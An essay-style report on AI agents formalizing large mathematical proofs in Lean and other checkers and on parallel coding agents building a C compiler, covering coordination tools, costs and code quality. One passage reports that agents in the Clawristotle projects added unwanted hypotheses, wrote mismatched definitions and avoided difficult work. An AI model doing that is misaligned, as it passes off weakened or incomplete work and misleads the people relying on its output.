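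In Tau Ceti, a program looks every hour for a recent working version of Mathlib and proposes upgrading to it unless an upgrade is already under way. Agents repair whatever breaks, and the upgrade has to pass the usual tests and review. Frequent small upgrades should be easier than the Fermat project's jump across three versions of Lean, although they may not reduce the total amount of repair.

The weak point is that models review other models' work. RepoProver's AI reviewers did not prevent the many apparent divergences that the Washington group found. Tau Ceti's rubrics are more detailed and more adversarial, but Lean FRO has not published an error rate for its reviewers. It has a prototype for comparing these reviewers, using both human and AI judges. The feature that starts reviews automatically is currently switched off, so somebody has to start each one from the command line. Lean FRO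 says it doesn't really have a budget for reviews.

Lean FRO also accepts that definitions written by AI are untrustworthy at first. It is working on tools to audit them, and it expects confidence to grow as agents prove more theorems with each definition and connect it to other parts of mathematics. That may work if an agent that finds something odd has the authority and instructions to correct the definition. In RepoProver, agents ran into the faulty Bender–Knuth map, but no agent had the job of correcting it.

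Lean FRO's description of Tau Ceti doesn't give the number of lines, theorems or finished roadmaps. It lists roadmaps in six areas, from partial differential equations to knot Floer homology. The library already contains a substantial amount of code, since compiling it from source takes hours, according to the description. There are no published measurements of duplication or faithfulness either, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether Tau Ceti's rules produce better code than Prove2Me did.

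Tau Ceti also has more modest goals than Mathlib. It aims to produce mathematics that is correct and reusable, and leaves people to make it clear and elegant. Tau Ceti's contributors will not submit its material to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors are free to adapt it.

### The case for the Fermat code

Neither Mathlib nor Imperial's project contains a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's code does, and it assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. In 2029, Imperial's project will still rely on results from the 1980s that have not been proved in Lean. Anthropic's agents built many objects that Mathlib lacked, including Hecke algebras, Néron models, and modular curves with their Jacobians. Some of this work could guide more general versions of these objects.

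It may also be unfair to judge the code as a library, because the Fermat run's task was to verify a one-off result, and it succeeded. Liehr and colleagues treat that task as separate from building a reusable library and say the two call for different advice.

Buzzard went further in a comment for Anthropic's announcement, concluding that such AI-written proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon". His reason was that agents had built the proof in many layers, using theorems that other agents had proved from earlier ones, and the whole structure held up. This is good evidence that agents can build on agent-written code within one project. Building on it from outside is harder, because a newcomer has to find the right theorem among 29,511, work out what it covers and keep it compiling.

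Six weeks later, Buzzard was one of seven Lean experts who wrote that the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal proof is valuable only for what people can do with it besides confirming the theorem. Buzzard himself was already 99.9% sure of it. The argument is weaker for new results, where confirmation matters much more. Avigad and colleagues acknowledge this for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, whose written proof is mostly incomprehensible.

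Their best evidence comes from an attempt to reuse AI-written code. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on sphere packing, which a group of people was already working on. The group tried to clean up the company's code for the eight-dimensional case but found this more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and wrote their own version with plenty of help from AI. This is a single case, and the experts who describe it accuse the company of trying to "hijack" the project. Alonso (2026) points out in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* that these experts are also prominent members of the Lean and Mathlib community, so it is no surprise that they judge code by a library's standards.

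Some of the Fermat code's defects would matter less if agents could rewrite it easily, as they did in November 2026 when they shortened a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17 million lines to 76,000. But if rewriting is that easy, there is also less reason to maintain the original.

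## The Riemann hypothesis proof: 17 million lines rewritten as 76,000

The best evidence on rewriting comes from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. He published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. The archive has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The code averages 21 lines per theorem or lemma and 99 per file, with almost no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it.

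The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The archive also proves the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Claude had tried and failed to solve the original problem in August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

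*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components and places the difficulty in one estimate. According to this estimate, a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to x differs from its expected size by less than roughly √x throughout certain very long stretches of numbers. A zero with real part 0.6 would push the difference up to about x^0.6 somewhere in those stretches, so the estimate rules out such a zero. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line with real part ½, so ruling out zeros to the right of the line also rules out those to the left.

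Proving the estimate requires chains of about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. The proof also uses a great deal of modern number theory that nobody had formalized in Lean.

### Checking the five theorems

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The independent checkers mattered because the archive uses Lean 4.33.1, which contains the bug behind Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's theorem. One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he had only just written the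 checker, after AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers.

The archive has five main theorems, and only the statement about the zeta function comes from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release supplies its own definitions for the statements about Dirichlet L-functions, so a person has to read those definitions. These statements cover only zeros with real part strictly greater than 0, because they would be false if they included zeros with real part exactly 0. For example, (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s) is a Dirichlet L-function, and its first factor is zero at infinitely many points with real part 0. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) links to his explanation of why all five statements mean what they should.

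### What is known about the agents

Much less is known about how Claude wrote the code. Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed how many agents took part, what harness they ran in, how they shared their work or what the project cost. Nor has either said whether the agents used Prove2Me or anything like its cards.

Alpöge's note includes a timeline of the mathematical ideas. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related argument, to 16 November, when the generalized result was complete. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine article that describes months of repeated work with Claude, guided by Alpöge's expertise. Neither account describes how the coding was organized.

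If Claude wrote all the Lean code between 6 October and the release, it averaged about 390,000 lines a day, more than twenty times RepoProver's rate. To reach that pace, many agents probably worked in parallel, although a program may have generated some of the code, as one did in the Fermat project.

The large number of small files does not establish that Alpöge's agents kept statements and proofs in separate files, as on Prove2Me, because Lean projects end up with many small files for other reasons too. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a Lean library that verifies the hypothesis numerically for zeros up to a height of 10⁸, with more than 6 million files averaging about 40 lines each.

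### Removing unused code

Volunteers soon set up a project called rh-trim to check, map and shrink the archive. Their findings appear in Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, many of them established mathematical theories that Mathlib lacks.

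The volunteers then used automatic tools to delete everything the main theorems do not depend on. This removed at most about 8% of the code, leaving about 16 million lines, and the trimmed version never compiled.

The treemap's import graph shows that every file except the last is imported by at least one other file, although a commenter on the forum Hacker News reported 204 files that nothing used. Importing a file doesn't mean using everything in it, so the graph is compatible with rh-trim's 8%.

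The low figure means that the proof, as written, relies on nearly all of its code. The Fermat run was similar, with less than 3% of its proved theorems unused. The Riemann figure doesn't show how much effort the agents wasted, because Alpöge may have left abandoned work out of the release.

Code can be used in a proof and still be unnecessary. Suppose one file defines a number as "nice" if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. A second file proves that every multiple of 6 is nice, and a third proves the reverse. A fourth proves that adding 6 to a nice number gives another nice number. A fifth proves that adding 6 to a multiple of 6 gives another multiple of 6, by converting the original number to a nice number, adding 6 and converting back. A tool that looks for unused code has to keep all five files, because the last one depends on the other four. But the final result can be proved in one line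 without those four files: if n = 6k, then n + 6 = 6(k + 1).

Copies of a helper lemma escape such a tool as well, because each file uses its own.

### The rewrite

On 25 November, five days after the release, Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau published *grh-lean*, a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. He said he worked on it with colleagues and Claude in a sprint of a few days. According to Jay, Claude wrote all of the Lean code and documentation, while the people mainly gave direction and advice.

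The project has one edition for readers, with extensive documentation and guides to the code, and another that is as short as its makers could get it.

| | Original | Readable edition | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 175,187 | 801 | 792 |
| All lines | 17.4 million | 477,000 | 113,000 |
| Lines of code only | about 15 million | about 300,000 | about 76,000 |
| Average lines per file | 99 | 595 | 143 |

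The 15 million is Sernau's round figure for the original and presumably leaves out blank lines. Jay's headline reduction of more than 99.5% slightly exaggerates the change because it compares the compact edition's lines of code with all the lines in the original. Counted the same way, the original is 150 to 200 times as long as the compact edition and 36 to 50 times as long as the readable edition.

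The new version also builds faster. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours on a large rented machine, while the new version takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, provided that Mathlib is already compiled. The second machine is much smaller, so the saving in computing is larger than the difference in hours. But build times for the original vary a lot with the hardware. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that his build finished on the day of the release.

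The compact edition is also easier to check. The original's exported proof, which independent checkers read, is 61.6 gigabytes. Lean's own kernel checks such a file on a single thread, and according to Maier, it had still not finished on the morning of 22 November. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through Lean's kernel and five other checkers in five hours, and all six accepted it. He also confirmed that its five theorem statements are identical to the original's.

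Sernau outlined the method but said he could not reveal much about it. He started by "unrolling definitions", or replacing each defined term with its full meaning, which produced one long, flat proof. He then looked for parts to simplify and packed the result back into definitions and lemmas.

In the nice numbers example, unrolling replaces "nice" with "divisible by 2 and by 3" and copies the short proofs from the other files into the last one. That file then shows the whole detour, from a multiple of 6 to a number divisible by 2 and 3 and back again. Once the agent cuts the detour, it can delete the definition of "nice" and the lemmas about it. An agent that tidied one file at a time would probably miss this, since each file is reasonable by itself. Sernau described simplifying across file boundaries as the method's main benefit.

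The proof is too long for a model's context window even before unrolling, which expands every definition and makes it longer. Claude must therefore have worked on one portion at a time, but Sernau has not explained how he chose the portions or whether several agents worked in parallel.

Unrolling was not enough for some parts, which needed completely new arguments. Sernau mentioned one that let him drop everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, which concerns number systems built from roots of unity. Jay adds that Sernau's team carried over much of the background theory from the original and then thoroughly rewrote it.

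### Where the 17 million lines came from

The mathematics accounts for very little of the original's length. The compact edition proves all five theorems on top of Mathlib in 113,000 lines, including comments and blank lines. That is less than 1% of the original, and a shorter proof may exist.

Line counts are a poor guide to mathematical content. The numerical check up to a height of 10⁸ takes 66 million lines, excluding documentation and blank lines, but establishes only a special case of what the compact edition proves in 76,000. Style also affects length. Sernau's two editions differ in length by a factor of about four.

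Judging by Rh-trim's figure of 6.6% for the final argument, the rewrite shortened that argument as well as the background theory. If the figure refers to lines, the final argument took up about 1.1 million lines in the original, more than ten times the length of the entire compact edition.

The first proof was so long partly because Alpöge and Claude were looking for any proof at all, and had no reason to tidy an approach before they knew it would work. Alpöge suspected that he had built odd choices into the argument, and predicted on the day of the release that "it will be massively simplified, likely immediately". One simplification replaced the material on Vandiver's conjecture with a new argument, which reorganizing the old code would not have produced.

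It is harder to say how much came from the way the agents divided the work, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how they divided it. Exact copying can't be the main explanation unless it was far more common than in the Fermat code, where about a fifth of the lines in proof files were copies. Removing copies at that rate, along with rh-trim's 8% of unused code, would make the archive about 1.4 times shorter, but it would still be more than 100 times as long as the rewrite.

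Sernau's success in simplifying across file boundaries suggests that the files did not fit together well. This could easily happen with many agents. For example, one might prove a lemma for n = 2 and another for n = 3 when a single proof would cover every n. A team with a good search tool and strict reviewers might have noticed the overlap. But a single agent can produce the same redundancy over several weeks if it forgets what it wrote earlier, so redundant code isn't specifically evidence of bad teamwork.

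Sernau could help settle this by publishing a breakdown of what he removed: copies, special cases replaced by a general lemma, detours, and arguments he replaced with better ones. Without one, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that better mathematics and better organization both contributed, and that simple deletion would have contributed little.

### Cleaning up later instead of starting with good structure

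The rewrite is a strong argument against spending much effort on tidy code during the first proof. Rules about duplication, generality and file length slow a team down, and some of the code they improve won't be in the final version. Gloeckle and colleagues likewise advised tightening the rules only near the end of a project. In the Riemann project, the tidying took days and was done after the proof was finished.

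The approach worked partly because the five final statements were fixed and a program could confirm at any time that the new code still proved them. Claude was therefore free to discard any intermediate definition or lemma. This would not be possible in a library such as Mathlib, because other people's proofs depend on its intermediate results.

Sernau's team threw away far more than it repaired, as the sphere-packing group did with Math, Inc.'s code. The team used the original more as a guide to the proof than as material to edit. Calling this "cleanup" misleadingly suggests that most of the original survives.

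The rewrite also required a finished proof. Anthropic's failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem never produced one, and rewriting their code could not have supplied the missing parts of the argument. The Riemann case therefore supports postponing work on code quality. It is much weaker evidence on whether agents need a shared plan and a record of what they have proved while they work, especially as nobody has disclosed what Alpöge's agents had.

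Postponing the work also has drawbacks. Alpöge's agents had to write 17 million lines, and dozens of people then had to compile them. Anthropic has not published the cost of either the original or the rewrite, so we can't tell whether a more orderly first attempt would have been cheaper. It might also have been slower, or have failed.

The rewrite may not need to be expensive. Jay quotes an online commenter, jychang, who was working on a shorter version when Sernau's appeared. This commenter used a single agent running GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 ChatGPT plan, and avoided subagents because they used up his weekly allowance too quickly. He estimated that he had finished about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines. If that is accurate, one agent with a complete proof to consult could redo in days much of what presumably took a large effort the first time. But the estimate is unverified, and the remaining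 30% may have included the hardest parts.

jychang complained that Anthropic's engineers had a huge allowance, a faster mode and as many subagents as they liked. Outsiders faced a legal obstacle as well, because Alpöge released the original without a licence. Sernau's version has an open-source licence, so anyone can now modify and redistribute it.

It is still unclear how well the new code would serve as a library. It has about 200 times fewer files, which should make it easier to maintain. If an upgrade of Lean and Mathlib affected 26% of the files, as it did with the Fermat project's proof files, about 200 files would need changes in the compact edition, compared with 45,000 in the original. But the compact edition's files may break more often, because very short proofs tend to rely heavily on Lean's automation, which can behave differently after an upgrade. Neither edition has published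 figures on duplication or on how general its theorems are.

The readable edition is a better candidate for reuse, but somebody still has to check that its explanations match the code. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch between the Lean and written proofs of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. When Sernau published the two editions, no mathematician had read the whole proof, and there was no accompanying paper.

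Jay roughly calculates that the compact edition would come to about 1,300 pages of mathematics, at the original draft's ratio of lines to pages. That is long, but specialists could read it. Before the shorter version appeared, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the original with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide explains how the hypothesis follows from the main estimate and reduces that estimate to thirteen further claims, none of which it fully proves.

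## Formal mathematics done with little coordination tooling

The commenter who tried to shorten the Riemann proof used a single agent on an ordinary subscription. Almost a year earlier, Josef Urban, a longtime researcher in automated reasoning, had used a similar setup to formalize much of the general topology in a standard textbook by James Munkres, as he describes in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026).

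Urban used Megalodon, a little-known proof checker based on set theory, instead of Lean. In *Autoformalization using Megalodon*, Chow (2026) asked Lean's users what they could learn from the project. One replied that AI companies probably don't train their models on Megalodon. If so, such training does not explain the agent's success.

### One agent, one file and one prompt

Urban ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, mostly with the model ChatGPT 5.2, inside a sandbox. A short script checked the agent's terminal every minute. If nothing had changed, the script re-entered the same prompt, with instructions to read a file of rules and follow it for as long as possible. Urban estimates that the agent received this prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks.

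The agent wrote about 160,000 lines between 21 November 2025 and 4 January 2026, 130,000 of them in the last two weeks. By then the project was longer than RepoProver's textbook. Those two weeks cost about $100, or half a month's subscription. One tool estimated that the same usage would have cost roughly $300 a day at per-token prices, or about $4,000 for the two weeks.

The whole formalization was in one file with no branches to merge, and Megalodon could check nearly 170,000 lines in 32 seconds on Urban's notebook. But the file was far too long for the agent's context window, so the agent needed a record of the project outside it. Urban supplied some of the files below and had the agent write the rest.

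| File | Contents | Comparable tool in a team project |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Instructions, in their 14th version by January | Contributor guidelines |
| Numbered backups | Complete copies of the formalization | Version control |
| Numbered change notes | A summary of the work behind each backup | Commit messages |
| Progress files | The status of each of the book's 39 sections | Task list |
| Dependency files | Each theorem's length, what it uses, and whether it relies on anything unproved | Dependency graph |
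| Trusted definitions | Earlier definitions the agent should build on | Approved statements |

Urban added several rules after accidents. The agent once returned to an old backup and lost 9,000 lines, more than a day's work. Urban then told it to compare the size of each new backup with the last one and justify any decrease. Another rule required the agent to search the existing definitions and theorems before adding one, to avoid duplicates.

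Urban added the dependency files fairly late, when he suspected that one unproved fact about the real numbers was blocking many theorems. He thinks they helped the agent navigate. The progress files, which were meant to keep the agent from neglecting parts of the book, had mixed results.

The agent's session twice grew too large to continue. Each time, Urban replaced it with a copy from 18 December, so on 2 January the agent lost about two weeks of memory. It kept working, which suggests that the files held most of what it needed.

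Quality is harder to judge. Early on, the agent wrote placeholders and special cases instead of general statements, as RepoProver's agents did, so this fault can occur without a team. Urban published ChatGPT's assessment of 30 major results and warned that it might contain errors. One of these results in the book is that the product of finitely many connected spaces is connected. The listed formal theorem covers only two spaces, but ChatGPT praised its "correct induction on finite products". The general case follows by a routine argument.

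### Twelve terms of an infinite sum

The agent's largest detour arose because Munkres proves the Tietze extension theorem in section 35 but defines complete metric spaces only in section 43. By this theorem, a continuous real-valued function on a closed subset of a suitable space extends continuously to the whole space. The proof builds the extension as an infinite sum, in which each term corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones, so it needs facts about uniform convergence and completeness.

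The agent tried to keep to this order. Without the convergence results, it wrote out the terms of the sum one at a time and reached the twelfth. The proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408 in almost four hours, although no finite number of terms could complete it. The agent then moved the convergence material ahead of the theorem and finished the proof in 10,369 lines. Urban estimates that about 6,000 lines written along the way did not help the final argument.

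A better workspace might not have prevented this. Megalodon has a placeholder for missing proofs, like Lean's `sorry`, and Urban's rules encouraged the agent to use it. The agent could have stated the convergence result early and proved it later, but it was slow to identify it as the result it needed.

### Finishing the book, and adding more agents

Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban report in *Agent Hunt* that the topology project had more than 350,000 lines on 18 February 2026 and was still unfinished. It was complete by July, according to Kaliszyk's slides, *Formal Proof with LLMs* (2026).

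*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes how a group including Urban also formalized all 39 sections in another proof assistant. That version has 85,472 lines and took 24 days of active work. About 83% of the interaction with the agent was automated, and people stepped in mainly to correct the agent's habits, such as picking easy goals. Isabelle's strong tool for finding proofs automatically probably accounts for some of the difference in length.

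Brown and colleagues thought one agent was too slow, so they put four on the algebraic topology in the second part of Munkres's book. All four edited the same file through a shared git repository. The group introduced several controls for this:

- **Fixed statements.** One agent first spent about eight hours writing 230 definitions and 393 theorem statements. A script that the agents had to run before each commit checked that nobody had changed them.
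- **Locks.** An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10% of its bounty in play money. Each agent could hold ten locks.
- **Bounties.** Agents earned play money for proofs and could offer it to others for proving a lemma.

The four agents together wrote about 39,000 lines a day for nearly three days, compared with an average of 7,000 for Urban's single agent. Each of the four wrote roughly as much per day as Urban's agent did in its best two weeks, when it averaged about 9,300 lines. The comparison is loose, because the four ran on newer models and lines were counted differently. Still, the four evidently did not get in one another's way enough to cancel the benefit of working in parallel.

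The agents sometimes interfered with one another. An agent named Bob had nearly finished a 3,716-line proof but had no locks left to reserve the theorem. Another agent replaced the proof with a complete one and collected the bounty. A third agent used the wrong version of Megalodon and committed incorrect theorems until people noticed. Brown and colleagues did not run the agents without locks or bounties, so the experiment can't show how much these controls helped.

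### Clawristotle's two Lean projects

*Clawristotle* (2026), a public code repository, contains two smaller Lean projects, both complete. In each, a mathematician chose the theorem, settled the definitions and checked the final statement, while AI systems wrote the code.

The first theorem is that in any smooth steady state of a standard set of equations for a plasma (a gas of charged particles), the particles' velocities follow the usual bell-shaped distribution. Ilin (2026) reports in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* that Gemini DeepThink produced the written proof, Claude Code translated it into Lean, and the prover Aristotle proved 111 lemmas. Ilin wrote no code but sent 229 prompts in ten days.

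The agents added unwanted hypotheses, wrote definitions that did not match and avoided difficult work. Ilin found it useful to separate the abstract part of the proof from the concrete part and to have the agents look for faults in their own output. A person still had to review the key definitions and statements.

The second project formalizes Alexander Grothendieck's theorem that certain algebraic invariants of an n-dimensional space vanish above degree n. This formalization is half as long as the first but took more than three times as many days.

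| | Plasma theorem | Grothendieck's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 10,445 | 5,061 |
| Days | 10 | 35 |
| Cost at API prices | about $6,300 | about $15,000 |
| Cost per line | $0.60 | $3.00 |

Ilin puts the first project's cost at only $200, presumably the price of subscriptions. At API prices, the first project was not dramatically cheaper than RepoProver, which cost about $0.77 per line, and the second was much more expensive per line. Simple tools did not make these proofs cheap, though the two theorems may have been harder than a typical page of Grinberg's textbook.

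### Sixty subagents and the zeta function

In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related result. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part ½, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, it used 31 million output tokens in two sessions of Claude Code. Those tokens would cost about $1,550, excluding input tokens, at the price of $50 per million used to estimate the cost of the Fermat run.

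Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, gave Claude the problem and later sent mostly encouragement. Claude tried 650 ideas in its first attempt, and none worked. In its second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts.

| Part played | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Developed the key ideas | 2 |
| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 |
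| Looked for new ideas without success | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped write the paper | 2 |

Anthropic does not explain how the subagents got these roles or whether they shared any files. Claude may have assigned the roles, or Anthropic may have sorted the subagents into groups afterwards.

The proof depends on a compact idea. Claude combined earlier results into a single quadratic form, in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. It then used an inequality based on an average and an average of squares. For example, if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers are positive. The two subagents with the key ideas could pass on an argument like this in a few pages. Claude wrote the Lean version separately with another member of staff.

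### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI used far more agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines the method. Staff divided the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. Agents could run code, read stored web pages and send messages within their group.

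Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and its proof came 88 hours after the first agents started.

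The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 tokens for every message sent. If the 10,000 agents in the successful group sent all the messages, each sent about one every 20 minutes. These rates suggest that the agents did most of their work alone.

Simon Willison calculated on his blog that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives mentioned "millions of dollars" to reporters, which is consistent with these figures.

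OpenAI does not mention a shared repository, a task list or a graph of statements, though it may have used them. It also does not say how many agents contributed to the final argument. It replaced the model with a better one during the run, so the number of agents alone can't explain the success.

The case is weak evidence about large formal projects because the 10,000 agents were looking for a written proof. GPT-6 Astra did the Lean formalization afterwards, in 17 hours, and OpenAI has not described how that work was organized.

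### One prompt for each problem

A month later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, or 377 according to Torres. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says "almost all" did. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

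These are striking results for one agent, but OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and solved roughly 9% of them. Nothing published shows whether a team of agents would have solved more. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and Torres notes that in mid-November many had not yet gone through the standard checks.

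The biggest result proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which was the strongest step towards the Riemann hypothesis at the time. OpenAI says this result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

Some papers in the release depend on others. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in rational numbers, and it relies on two of the other new papers. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how an agent could have used those papers if the agents worked separately. Staff may have coordinated the work by giving the papers to the agent.

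A single prompt can also set up a team of agents. For another of its proofs, OpenAI released a prompt that had the model delegate work to up to 64 parallel agents, Scientific American reports. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that most of the prompt was "scaffolding" to make the model put in enough effort.

### Where simple arrangements have failed

Most of these projects had more coordination than a short description suggests. Urban's text files served much the same purpose as a blueprint, and both Clawristotle projects had version control, a blueprint and a mathematician in charge. At OpenAI, staff passed findings between groups. The proof checker also helps, because an agent returning to a project can trust an accepted proof without rereading it. Urban and Ilin worked without merge queues, separate reviewers and other arrangements for many simultaneous writers.

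The projects also differed in how much their parts depended on one another. Urban's proof of the Tietze theorem directly uses 36 definitions and 106 theorems from the same file, so changing one of those definitions could break it. In the search for a better bound on the zeta function's zeros, 30 subagents could fail without affecting the others. The October problems were mostly separate from the start. Agents searching for a proof can therefore manage with messages and summaries, while agents building one large formal proof have to agree on exact statements.

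Urban's project is thus the strongest case against elaborate tools, because it shows that one agent with good notes can evidently handle a formalization of more than 400,000 lines. The file had passed that length by 19 February, and the agent went on to finish the book.

Nobody has established at what point formalization with little coordination tooling stops working. Gloeckle and colleagues' first design failed on a whole textbook, but it relied on one agent's context window, while Urban's agent kept its records in files. The early Fermat attempts can't be counted as a failure of simple tools either, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what tools those agents had.

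Time may be the first limit on a single agent. At 7,000 lines a day, Urban's agent would have needed about four years to write the 10.5 million lines of the Fermat proof. Newer models are faster, but writing a proof of that length within weeks will probably require many agents working at once.

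## Compilers and browsers written by parallel coding agents

Parallel agents have also written large programs in ordinary programming languages, where no kernel can certify their work as correct. The agents rely mainly on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with known answers. Two projects from early 2026 organized their agents differently. Anthropic used 16 agents to write a C compiler, with no agent managing the others. Cursor's web browser project used about 2,000 agents at its peak, including planning agents that assigned tasks to the rest.

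### Sixteen agents and a folder of lock files

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the simple harness he used. Each agent had a sealed-off environment and its own copy of a shared git repository, and a short script started a new session whenever one ended.

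An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks` in the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task at once, git accepted only the first file, and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the text file. The agents could not send one another messages. Each usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. They kept progress files because every session started with no memory of earlier ones.

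Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. A full run took so long that agents could waste hours on it, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it notice when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so together they still covered the whole suite. He also gave a few agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticizing the design.

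### Why every agent got stuck on Linux

The early work was easy to divide because the test suites contained hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could fix a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different small open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

The agents could not divide the Linux kernel this way because it is one large program that either works or doesn't. Every agent hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents didn't help. Lock files would probably not have helped either, since no agent could see the next fault until one of them had fixed the current one.

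Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to divide the work again. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could narrow the search by compiling more of the files with GCC.

Suppose the kernel had eight files and Claude's compiler mistranslated files 3 and 7. Every agent that compiled all eight files would hit the same fault first. With GCC compiling the other files, one agent might test files 1, 3 and 4 and trace the failure to file 3, while another tests files 5, 7 and 8 and traces it to file 7. This let the agents work in parallel until the compiler could handle every file. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

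### The finished compiler and the faults its tests missed

The agents wrote the compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as several other large programs, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, so the result depended on the model as well as the harness.

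Carlini also lists the compiler's weaknesses:

- **Startup code.** Linux on an ordinary PC starts in an old 16-bit mode, and its code for this must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for this part.
- **Missing tools.** Its own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's.
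- **Speed.** The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.
- **Fragility.** New features and repairs often broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations and did not fully succeed.

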